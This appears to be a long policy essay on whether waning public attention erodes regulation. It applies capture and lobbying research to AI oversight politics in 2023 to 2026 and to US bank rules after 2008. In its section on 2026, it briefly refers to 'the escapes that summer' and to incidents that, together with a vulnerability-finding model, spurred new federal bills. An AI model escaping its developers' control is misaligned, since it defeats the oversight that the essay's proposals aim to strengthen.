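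That famous sentence claims too much, as a ProMarket essay on the article's fiftieth anniversary argues. Stigler's theory best explains rules that limit competition. It explains less well the safety rules that firms fought from the start, though a large AI developer might welcome expensive tests that its smaller rivals could not afford.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business influence depends mainly on salience, meaning how much attention voters pay to an issue, and only partly on money. He compared the politics of hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and argued that managers usually got the rules they wanted while voters paid no attention. Politicians deferred to the managers' expertise because they had little to gain from learning a technical subject that nobody would vote on. Once an issue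 became salient, business was much less sure of winning, because politicians could gain votes by opposing it.

In an earlier model by Weingast (1978), producers dominate an agency once voters stop considering the issue when they choose candidates, but a captured agency can recover when voters take the issue up again.

These accounts differ on what happens when attention returns. Stigler's gives little reason to expect an improvement, Bernstein's allows for reform after a crisis, and Culpepper's and Weingast's suggest that an agency could recover at any age. The product safety commission behaved more as Culpepper and Weingast would expect. After many toys with lead paint were recalled in 2007, Congress gave the commission more money and stronger powers. One case cannot show which account is right. The recovery also came only after the dangerous toys had reached children.

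### How common is capture?

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think people are far too quick to allege capture after any regulatory failure. Under their definition, regulation is captured only if it consistently favours the industry over the public and does so "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Someone who alleges capture should therefore be able to state what the public interest was, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately caused much of the shift.

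Much of the older scholarship falls short of this. Stigler recommended inferring a law's true purpose from who gained by it. But every regulation makes somebody better off, so a search for winners will always find some. Scholars also often cite an 1892 letter by Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national regulator of American railways. He predicted that the commission would come to share the railways' outlook as it grew older, and wrote that "the part of wisdom is not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". The letter influenced Bernstein. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows what one man with a stake in the outcome expected, not what the commission did.

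The US rule on cotton dust bears more directly on lasting oversight. The workplace safety agency made textile mills reduce the dust, and once the large firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes to the rule. The economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued it as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss object that inertia, the general difficulty of changing American policy, or public support for the rule could explain its stability equally well. Whatever their motive, the large firms helped keep the rule in place when they stopped asking for changes.

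Later research has also weakened some well-known examples of regulatory capture. Scholars often cite the US radio regulator's refusal in 1927 to open more frequencies as a favour to existing broadcasters. Moss and a co-author found essentially no evidence of this, and showed that listeners and manufacturers had supported the decision too. The agency that oversaw offshore drilling became a symbol of capture after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Christopher Carrigan found that some of the pressure to favour the oil industry came from voters and from legislators, who had given the agency aims that were hard to reconcile.

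Moss and Carpenter argue that capture is usually a matter of degree. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, and C the loss that capture causes. The regulation is worth having if B − K is at least η, a threshold below which society would do better with something else. Capture is strong if it pushes the total below that threshold, so that

B − K − C < η

and it is weak otherwise. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare.

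Weak capture can still do a lot of damage. The hypothetical AI rule is worth $1.5 billion a year to the public and costs firms $500 million. If η is zero, capture could destroy up to $1 billion of value a year, two-thirds of the rule's benefit, and still count as weak, because keeping the rule would be better than abolishing it.

Moss and Carpenter also think that capture has changed since Stigler's time, and that firms now try to reduce regulation more often than they try to use it against competitors. They call capture that reduces regulation "corrosive capture," and it is the form closest to erosion.

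Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture may be too hard to pass. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls it exceptionally demanding and notes that perhaps no case meets it without controversy. The board that regulated American airlines until the 1980s comes closest, but even there the evidence of what the industry did is incomplete. People disagree about what the public interest is, and Engstrom (2013) observes that almost any policy position can be presented as serving it. Intent is also hard to prove when influence works through shared assumptions. An official who has spent years among an industry's experts may sincerely believe that what suits the industry suits the public. Carpenter and Moss accept that the test may miss some capture, but they consider that a smaller problem than seeing capture everywhere.

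Erosion of oversight can be widespread even if capture, strictly defined, is rare. An oversight body that loses half its inspectors has lost power whether an industry arranged it or a legislature was saving money.

### Money, and the advantage of existing policy

The richer side won only about half the time in the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, which suggests that industry attention alone is not enough to wear down any rule. They grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue into a "side" and compared the sides' resources. The richer side got what it wanted 45% to 56% of the time, depending on which resource they compared. By their own summary, resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

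One reason is that strong campaigns provoke strong opposition. When business groups and the White House pushed for permanent normal trade relations with China, much of the House Democratic leadership opposed them. Another is that rich and poor groups often work together. Drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually fight over prices, jointly lobbied for public money to buy AIDS drugs, with each company contributing $5,000 and each activist group $500. The resource that did seem to help was allies in the middle ranks of government, such as the chairs of congressional committees. An oversight body with little public support may therefore be safer than it looks if a few such people care about it.

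Money could still do harm despite these findings. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that existing policy already reflects earlier victories, so wealthy groups can keep their advantage without winning most new policy fights. Businesses and trade associations spent an average of about $1 million each on lobbying, more than five times as much as citizens' groups, and had more say over which issues came up at all. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) adds that a few entrenched groups' preferences may matter even when the two sides' total spending cancels out.

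The method also missed some of the places where erosion is most likely. Most of the 98 issues involved Congress, and Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercounted small regulatory matters, which company lawyers and engineers often handle without registering as lobbyists. A change to an inspection schedule might never have entered the sample. The study found almost no correlation between an issue's salience and whether policy changed (0.04 after two years and 0.11 after four), but this doesn't refute Culpepper, whose claim is about who benefits from the policy.

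The clearest result was that existing policy usually survives. After four years, policy had not changed on 58 of the 98 issues, had changed modestly on 13, and had changed significantly on 27. Attention is scarce in government too, and many campaigns for change failed because no one with power took them up. Defenders of existing policy often only had to raise doubts about the cost or side effects of a proposed change. The legislators who decided what came to a vote had often helped write the existing policy, and experts in each field could quickly point out what a proposal had overlooked.

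This bias works against anyone who wants to create an AI regulator, because opponents only need to stop the bill at one of many stages. Once the regulator exists, its opponents face the same obstacles. They have to find a legislator willing to spend time on repeal, explain why repeal is urgent, and get the bill through both houses of Congress. Public inattention can then help the regulator, since an issue that nobody is talking about rarely gets floor time.

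The protection is weaker for a new rule. After the November 2000 election, the departing Clinton administration issued broad rules to protect workers from physical strain on the job. Businesses were furious, and Congress revoked the rules within months, before employers had to comply. The new labor secretary promised a replacement but did not pursue it. No firm had yet bought equipment to meet the rules, so none had a reason to defend them, whereas the large textile mills arguably had a reason to defend the cotton dust standard.

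Even for established policies, four years is a short time. If 27 in every 98 contested policies changed significantly every four years, only about a fifth would go twenty years without a significant change. The rate may not stay constant, and some of the changes would strengthen oversight. Still, most contested policies could undergo major revision within a generation, even if the bias toward the status quo looks overwhelming during one presidency.

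The bias also protects a body's founding law better than it protects the body's power. Repeal and preemption usually need new legislation, so they face all the obstacles that Baumgartner and colleagues describe. Weak enforcement, narrow rules and delegation to firms mostly need decisions inside the executive branch. Inflation can reduce a budget's value while the figure stays the same. Drift requires no decision, and the difficulty of passing laws makes it worse. A legislature that cannot agree to abolish an AI testing programme may also be unable to update the list of dangers the programme tests for.

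## AI oversight from 2023 to 2026

AI oversight has both lost and gained power since 2023. If fading public attention weakens oversight, the losses should have come after attention began to fade.

### An executive order and its repeal

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Americans grew more uneasy about AI over the following year. The Pew Research Center asks Americans each year how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

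On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of their safety tests. Congress had not passed these requirements into law, so the next president could cancel them without its approval.

In its platform of July 2024, the Republican Party promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, on the grounds that it held back innovation. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration replaced it with a new order and a plan that Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, calls deregulatory.

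Public concern about AI held steady. In Pew's surveys, 51% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2024, and 50% were in 2025. But prices and immigration dominated the 2024 presidential campaign and AI hardly featured, so Trump risked few votes by revoking Biden's executive order on AI.

### Narrower remits for two institutes

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on serious dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier the US vice president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

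The British institute seems to have changed less than the announcement implied. In *AI risks are here*, Bracy (2026) reports a panel discussion in which Andrew Strait, the institute's head of societal resilience, described its tests of AI-enabled cyberattacks but also talked about children who ask chatbots for advice on self-harm. In July 2024 the government promised legal requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

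The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and has since been renamed CAISSI. Mehta describes a shift towards standards and innovation, with the centre's evaluations concentrated on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. It has never had the power to make developers report incidents, but until January 2025 Biden's order required the largest developers to share their test results with the centre's parent department.

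Both changes came while about half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI. Among adults under 30, that share rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025.

### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The ban filled a few lines of a bill more than a thousand pages long. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it.

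Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, wrote to Congress to object to the ban on state AI laws, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. *Seductive Salience*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, describes the opposition as ranging from artists in Nashville to believers in AI catastrophe on a right-wing podcast. The opponents defeated the ban without agreeing on what AI policy should be.

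Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, through the annual defence bill, and failed. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. The industry also tried to influence elections. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reports that its political groups aimed to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them.

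States kept legislating. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger safety bill in September 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure and gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiations cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

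States were creating AI oversight in the same months that the federal government was dismantling it, and the level of national concern was the same for both. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, later ran for Congress. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that the AI industry made him a top target and that he lost.

### Delay and enforcement in Europe

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and most of its requirements were to take effect in stages over the next three years. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months. Large European companies had asked for a pause, and the Commission presented the delay as part of an effort to make Europe more competitive. Bracy reports that the EU amended parts of the Act in 2026 but went ahead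 with the rest.

The timetable for the rules on general-purpose models did not change, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month.

Pew's series covers only the United States, so it doesn't show how closely Europeans were paying attention. Still, a postponement of compliance dates is the kind of change that few voters anywhere would notice, while the companies that had to meet those dates almost certainly would.

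### Alarm returns in 2026

Bracy calls 2025 a "regulatory winter" and 2026 a possible spring. One cause of the change was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find thousands of weaknesses in the software the internet depends on. Soon after it appeared, Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity dangers of frontier AI.

Mythos showed what could go wrong before any disaster happened. It alarmed governments and businesses far more than the public. Pew's figure in June 2026 was 52%, up two points from the year before, in a survey of 3,488 adults. Simon MacDougall, who chaired the panel that Bracy describes, observed that the biggest shocks are not always the ones that produce regulation, because timing, press coverage and public pressure also matter.

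The escapes that summer gave Congress more to respond to. The three federal proposals that Hashim and colleagues compared differ in how much they would require of developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. None of the three would override stronger state laws. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

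Some Republicans also want a law. Two days after the midterms, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026) urged the party to write Trump's accord with the AI developers into statute before the 2028 election. Until Congress does so, a later president could drop the accord as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

### How much voters cared

Concern about AI in the United States rose sharply in 2023 and then stayed level overall, but it moved in opposite directions in different age groups. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% to 55%, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. The decline in the older group is the closest these figures come to showing that concern is fading. People in most age groups have become more likely to expect job losses. McClain and Park found that 71% of adults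 now think AI will mean fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024.

*Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey from October, before the midterms, in which about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress. About as many said the same of investigating the Trump administration, compared with eight in ten for the cost of living and seven in ten for the war with Iran. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that the economy also came first in Pew's ranking that month, with 84% of registered voters calling it very important to their vote. In the September poll that Gold describes, AI came last of 13 issues, yet half of the 1,502 voters said AI was moving too fast. A pro-regulation group that Bores had launched commissioned that poll,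 and it had no obvious reason to want AI to rank last.

Exit polls and other surveys seem to conflict on how much AI mattered to voters in the 2026 elections. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives the NBC exit poll's figure as 56% for AI and data centres together. Cygnal's post-election poll found that AI drove 1% of votes, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC survey in which 3% called data centres the country's most important issue.

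Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions. The more a question makes people choose between AI and other issues, the fewer choose AI.

| What the pollster asked about | Share of respondents | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% | McClain and Park |
| AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote | 56% | Gage |
| New AI laws a high priority for Congress | about 40% | Sanders and Catalini |
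| AI data centres the most important issue | 3% | Reason |
| AI as what drove their vote | 1% | Mills |

A voter can call five issues major factors but name only one as the most important. Reason also argues that the low figures miss people who object to data centres because they expect higher electricity bills, and who therefore tell pollsters that their main worry is the cost of living. That is plausible, and it means that some of the public's attention to AI depends on electricity prices. If bills stopped rising, those voters might lose interest in AI without changing their minds about it.

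The local ballot results were much clearer. Voters went against data centres on 40 of the 41 measures, approving 27 that restricted or expressed opposition to them and rejecting 13 that would have helped developers build. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, saw little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas voted.

In the 2026 midterms, Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms*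 (2026) rated the records of 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose their seats as favourable to AI.

None of this proves that AI moved many votes between the parties. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in a year when Trump was unpopular on most subjects. The Newsweek figure would be informative only if compared with the share of Republican winners with similar records. Reason argues that data centres did matter, but acknowledges that Democrats who featured them in advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that candidates had little to gain by attacking data centres because candidates of both parties had turned against them.

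This anger was mostly about data centres, which matters more for an oversight body. In a Gallup survey in May, seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their own community. Residents can win outright with a local ban, and then have no particular reason to care whether a federal centre in Washington keeps its evaluators.

### What the industry spends

The industry's lobbying has grown every year since oversight began. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech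 lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

Newer firms account for most of the growth in lobbying spending. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its own, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Lobbyists told the Financial Times that the industry was building a more permanent presence in Washington. Firms seldom stop lobbying once they have paid the costs of starting, so much of this capacity is likely to remain when AI is no longer in the news.

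AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 US midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Some of the money went to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and some went to groups that don't have to name their donors.

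Only part of the $180 million was spent trying to defeat regulation. The total includes money from Anthropic, which gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. If all of that gift is included, other donors gave about $140 million. The total also counts donations rather than spending. Leading the Future, the main network opposed to strict rules, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025 and ended the election with more than $20 million unspent.

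### Organised defenders of AI oversight

*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 elections by the middle of October. Gage counts only super PACs focused on AI, and found that by 6 November those that favoured regulation had spent $44.4 million and their opponents $27.9 million. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but this was untrue in the 2026 elections.

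A simple version of Olson's theory would not predict this. One reason is that his basic calculation assumes that members of a group count only their own gains. In the invented example, a safety rule is worth $5 a year to each of 300 million people, and a campaign to save it costs $10 million. A donor who cares about everyone else's $5 as much as their own would value one year of the rule at $1.5 billion, so paying the whole $10 million would make sense even if the campaign raised the rule's chance of survival by only 0.7 percentage points. A donor who gave other people's gains a hundredth of that weight would value the rule at $15 million, and the campaign would have to raise the chance by 67 points. A few rich and unusually altruistic people may therefore fund a campaign that millions of ordinary beneficiaries won't. Olson called a group "privileged" when at least one member gains enough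 to pay for the common good alone, although he was thinking of members with large private stakes.

AI safety has had such donors for years. One is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy with close ties to senior people in AI companies, especially Anthropic. A smaller one is Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good with its money. Eliosoff told Curi that Leading the Future's early fundraising prompted him to give, because he feared that a rich and ruthless group would frighten politicians into silence.

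Eliosoff's motive fits the finding of Baumgartner and colleagues that strong campaigns provoke strong opposition. The industry's super PACs drew opponents by announcing themselves publicly. His motive also suggests that such opposition would be weaker against an effort to leave an agency's posts unfilled or to narrow a definition in one of its rules, because donors would have much less to react to.

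The industry is also divided. Anthropic may support safety rules because it fears the technology, or because it can afford to comply and some of its rivals can't. Leading the Future's backers argue that regulation entrenches the largest firms. An oversight body's survival depends less on Anthropic's motive than on which rules the company would defend. An AI firm might spend much more to keep a disclosure law it already satisfies than to keep an inspector who could stop its next release. Nick Penniman, founder of the reform group Issue One, said at Newsweek's post-election event that some AI leaders ask for rules while hoping the rules won't do much.

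Some technology workers have acted against their employers' political interests, although Olson's theory implies that they should side with the firms that pay them, as many presumably do. Researchers at OpenAI and at the safety organisation Redwood have given their own money to candidates who favour regulation. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, has raised $11.7 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside the company. These workers follow AI every day as part of their jobs, learn of dangers before the public does, and are hard to replace.

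AI company employees who want to restrain their companies resemble the professionals whom Wilson credited with keeping agencies strict, except that they work for the regulated firms. Their influence may not last, because it depends on a shortage of AI researchers that automation may end, and because some of their wealth depends on their companies' success.

It is hard to tell what this money achieved. Leading the Future picked three competitive races in the general election and lost all three. AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $250 million, and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) finds that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. Two other groups campaigned against 11 candidates friendly to the AI industry, and all 11 lost, but Gage cautions that most of them were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans. The record of Anthropic's network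 is more revealing because it backed candidates from both parties. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, as one would expect if the national swing decided the races and the money made little difference.

Politicians may still conclude that accepting AI money is dangerous. Shaunna Thomas, the director of Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that the test was whether candidates who took the money and opposed regulation would lose, and whether people would see the money as a central reason. The belief that AI money costs candidates elections could protect oversight for some years, even if it were false.

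Defending oversight through elections risks making it partisan, and the more closely an oversight body is tied to one party, the more vulnerable it is when the other party wins. Trump's allies have begun to attack Anthropic and the safety advocates linked to effective altruism, and Thomas wants Democrats to make AI regulation their cause.

### Whether more attention would help

Advocates who worry about fading interest usually try to keep AI in the public eye. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this strategy in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They asked respondents what they knew about AI and automation, what economic effects they expected and what they wanted governments to do. They also recorded whether respondents signed petitions on Change.org.

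Respondents knew little about AI and expected it to be bad for jobs. Large numbers wanted governments to intervene, and many seemed willing to act. Battiston and colleagues then presented competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI. Each narrative shifted people's policy preferences toward its position, but the narratives made people less likely to take political action, and support for the most extreme petitions fell.

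A message can persuade people and still leave fewer of them willing to act. That would help explain why two-thirds of Americans favour more AI regulation but almost none of them vote on the issue. Battiston and colleagues think it also explains why politicians have hesitated to campaign on AI.

The experiment concerned jobs and automation, and fears of catastrophe may work differently. Campaigns also influence people over months, through friends, unions and local groups, whereas signing a petition takes a minute. The 2026 midterms also seem to conflict with the result. Politicians talked about data centres constantly that autumn, and voters opposed them almost everywhere they could. But a data centre is a particular building with a planning application, and opponents had a ballot measure to vote on, while national AI policy offers most people nothing so definite.

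Leicht worries instead that public attention would come and would do harm. Leicht argues that once some aspect of AI becomes a major political issue, policy on it will follow the national mood more than the merits. Voters who are angry about unemployment will blame AI whether or not AI caused it, and politicians will attach AI to the causes they already have. Leicht's example is a bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It fits their long campaign against corporate power, but Leicht considers it so incoherent that even sympathisers defend it only as a message.

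In Leicht's account, public attention helps to block policies, such as the ban on state AI laws, but is a poor way to design them. Leicht advises advocates on both sides to keep quiet about subjects where a slightly wrong law may be worse than none, such as frontier safety and international treaties, and to settle them among experts and legislators. Donors could even spend money persuading politicians to talk about something else.

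Leicht admits to being troubled by the objection that this plan is undemocratic because it delays the public's say, but replies that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution first and let voters judge the result. A more practical objection, drawn from Culpepper's work, is that business usually wins when the public isn't paying attention. Leicht answers that AI safety differs from past fights over tobacco because its advocates are well funded and well connected in Washington, and the spending figures for 2026 support that.

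Leicht's plan depends on public attention more than it first appears to. It assumes that companies will compromise now because they expect the public to be angrier later. If companies came to believe that the public would never get involved, they would have much less reason to bargain, and few people outside the negotiations would defend a settlement reached in private. Leicht's advice is about writing rules over the next two years or so, and it is less helpful for keeping them in force for thirty years.

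### What explains the losses

A change of government explains the revocation of Biden's order better than fading public attention does. The Republican Party promised the repeal, won the election and carried out the promise on its first day in office. Concern about AI was as high as it had been when Biden signed the order. Low salience still played a part, because it made the promise politically easy to keep. If AI had mattered to voters as much as the cost of living, the new president might have thought harder about revoking the order. But salience had been low throughout and had not fallen from an earlier peak.

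Competition with China explains more about which kinds of oversight survived. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 plan *Winning the Race*, referring to the race with China. A government in that position has reason to drop requirements that slow its own developers and to keep testing that helps with national security. The American institute roughly followed this pattern. It kept its work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, and was told to evaluate Chinese models as well. Britain's institute kept similar core work. A change of ruling party does not explain its new name, because the government had already been in office for seven months and had promised more regulation. Pressure from Washington and a wish for economic growth are likelier reasons.

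Events since then allow a rough comparison, because the same president was in office throughout 2025 and 2026. His administration cut back oversight in 2025, then signed an order on frontier cybersecurity and made an accord with the developers in 2026. The ruling party and the rivalry with China were the same in both years, but alarm had grown, first among officials who saw what Mythos could do and then more widely after the summer's incidents. This suggests that attention matters, though the attention of a few hundred officials may have mattered before the public's did.

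Three episodes come closer to what the thesis predicts. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and at least one member who voted for it had not noticed it. New York's legislators cut the RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation by 90% in negotiations that few residents are likely to have followed. The EU postponed its high-risk rules after companies asked for more time. Competition explains only part of the European delay. The rules that went ahead on schedule fall mainly on American developers, while the postponed ones would have imposed costs on thousands of European firms. The industry followed all three cases closely, while most voters did not. Only the House's ban failed, because organised groups found it in time.

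## US bank regulation after the 2008 crisis

American bank regulation offers evidence of what happens to safety rules after a decade of low public attention, which AI oversight is too new to provide. Congress rewrote the banking rules in 2010, when voters were furious with banks, and legislators, regulators and presidents have been revising them ever since.

### Public anger and the Dodd-Frank Act

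In the autumn of 2008, losses on mortgages brought several of the largest American financial firms close to failure, and Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the financial system. When the insurer AIG paid $165 million in bonuses after its own rescue, the House of Representatives voted 328 to 93 to tax such bonuses at 90%. Congress never enacted the tax, but it passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010.

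The Dodd-Frank Act created a council of regulators to watch for dangers to the whole financial system. It also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans. Banks with at least $50 billion in assets had to meet stricter standards, including regular stress tests of whether they could survive a deep recession. The Volcker Rule stopped banks with insured deposits from trading for their own profit. Gallup found soon afterwards that 61% of Americans approved of the new law, more than approved of the economic stimulus or the health care law.

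Attention was already falling by then. According to the Pew Research Center, the economic crisis filled nearly half of American news coverage in February and March 2009, but only about a sixth by that summer. In February 2009, 86% of Americans named an economic issue when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. By the spring of 2018, fewer than one in five did. Much of that decline reflects the recovery, and neither series measures interest in bank rules specifically. But distrust of banks lasted after attention fell, as public opinion on pollution had after 1970. In 2018 only 30% told Gallup they had much confidence in banks, compared with 41% in 2007.

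### Who helped write the Volcker Rule

Dodd-Frank required about 400 agency rules, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Who met most with regulators to try to shape the Volcker Rule* (2013). The Volcker Rule shows how much Congress left open. It barred banks from betting with their own money but let them buy and sell securities to serve customers. If a bank bought $50 million of a company's bonds from a pension fund and sold them two months later at a profit, the trade could be a service to the pension fund or a bet on the bonds. Regulators had to decide how to tell the difference.

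Lobbyists' meetings with regulators are normally secret. After Dodd-Frank, the Federal Reserve and three other agencies began disclosing these meetings, and the Los Angeles Times' *Financial reform law offers look at lobbyists' efforts to shape it* counted 18 on one day in September 2010. In *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec used the agencies' meeting logs to study the Volcker Rule in the months before they published a draft. She compared the logs with roughly 8,000 letters that the new council of regulators received when it asked for comments.

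The public sent most of the letters. More than 7,000 were form letters or variations on one, according to Better Markets' *Duke Law School's Kim Krawiec and the Sausage Making of Financial Reform*. Roll Call's *Rules of the Game* (2011) reports that citizens called the banks "fools", "hogs" and "criminals". But banks, their trade associations and their law firms accounted for more than nine in ten of the meetings.

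Officials can learn from an angry letter that people want a strict rule, but not how long a bank may hold a bond before the purchase counts as a bet. Most of the people who could discuss that question worked for banks. One exception was Occupy the SEC, an offshoot of the Occupy Wall Street protests, which brought in former traders and wrote a detailed commentary on the draft rule.

The imbalance lasted. Sunlight Foundation's *What the banks' three-year war on Dodd-Frank looks like* (2013) counted meetings with regulators on all parts of the law over three years. Goldman Sachs had 222 and JPMorgan Chase had 207. Americans for Financial Reform, the most active reform group, ranked 32nd with 43. Sunlight Foundation's earlier count, *Big banks dominate Dodd-Frank meetings with regulators* (2012), found that reform groups had been especially quiet in the second year. That finding is better evidence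 of fading attention than the polls, because it concerns people who had once cared about these particular rules.

However, counting meetings only measures access, which may not change anything. Bart Chilton, one of the regulators the banks visited repeatedly, told the Los Angeles Times that he didn't think the meetings were "a very valuable use of their time or mine". Banks also had more to explain, since they would have to apply the rule to thousands of trades a day. And they did not get everything they wanted. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades it had described as hedges, or protection against other losses. The final rule, in December 2013, made banks tie each hedge to specific risks, and JPMorgan's embarrassing loss may have influenced regulators more than many of the meetings did.

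Regulators relaxed the Volcker Rule in 2019, when far fewer people were paying attention to it. Among other changes, they dropped a presumption that any position a bank held for less than 60 days was proprietary trading.

### The case for looser rules

Some of the rules were probably too expensive for what they achieved. Mortgage losses did more to cause the 2008 crisis than banks' trading on their own account, so it was never clear how much safety the Volcker Rule's limits on such trading would add. Demos' *Wall Street's backlash against reform* reports, sceptically, that asset managers warned members of Congress the rule would slow bond trading and reduce returns for pension funds and individual savers. The warning had some merit, since the economists Jack Bao, Maureen O'Hara and Xing Zhou later found that dealers subject to the rule had become less willing to buy corporate bonds when ratings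 agencies downgraded them.

Small banks had a stronger complaint. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, because a bank of any size needs someone to read it, write a policy and keep records. In a hypothetical example, compliance takes two employees at $100,000 each. A local bank with $150 million in assets and a 1% annual return on them would spend about 13% of its $1.5 million profit on the rule. For a bank ten thousand times the size, the same cost would be a negligible share of profit. Few local banks had trading desks, and the government can close a failed one over a weekend without causing panic among depositors at other banks.

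The $50 billion threshold for stricter standards was also open to question. Congress had picked a round number and had not indexed it to inflation. Daniel Tarullo, the Fed governor who then oversaw bank supervision, suggested in 2014 that $100 billion might be a better threshold. Barney Frank, the former congressman for whom the act is partly named, agreed that $50 billion was too low, although he had become a director of a bank that stood to gain from a higher figure.

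A rollback can be a correction. Exempting a small bank from the Volcker Rule barely reduces a regulator's ability to prevent a crisis, and may free examiners for more useful work. But the same bill can also include changes that do weaken oversight.

### The 2018 law

The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of May 2018 exempted most banks with less than $10 billion in assets from the Volcker Rule and simplified some mortgage rules for small lenders. It also raised the asset threshold for automatic stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion, which released about two dozen large banks.

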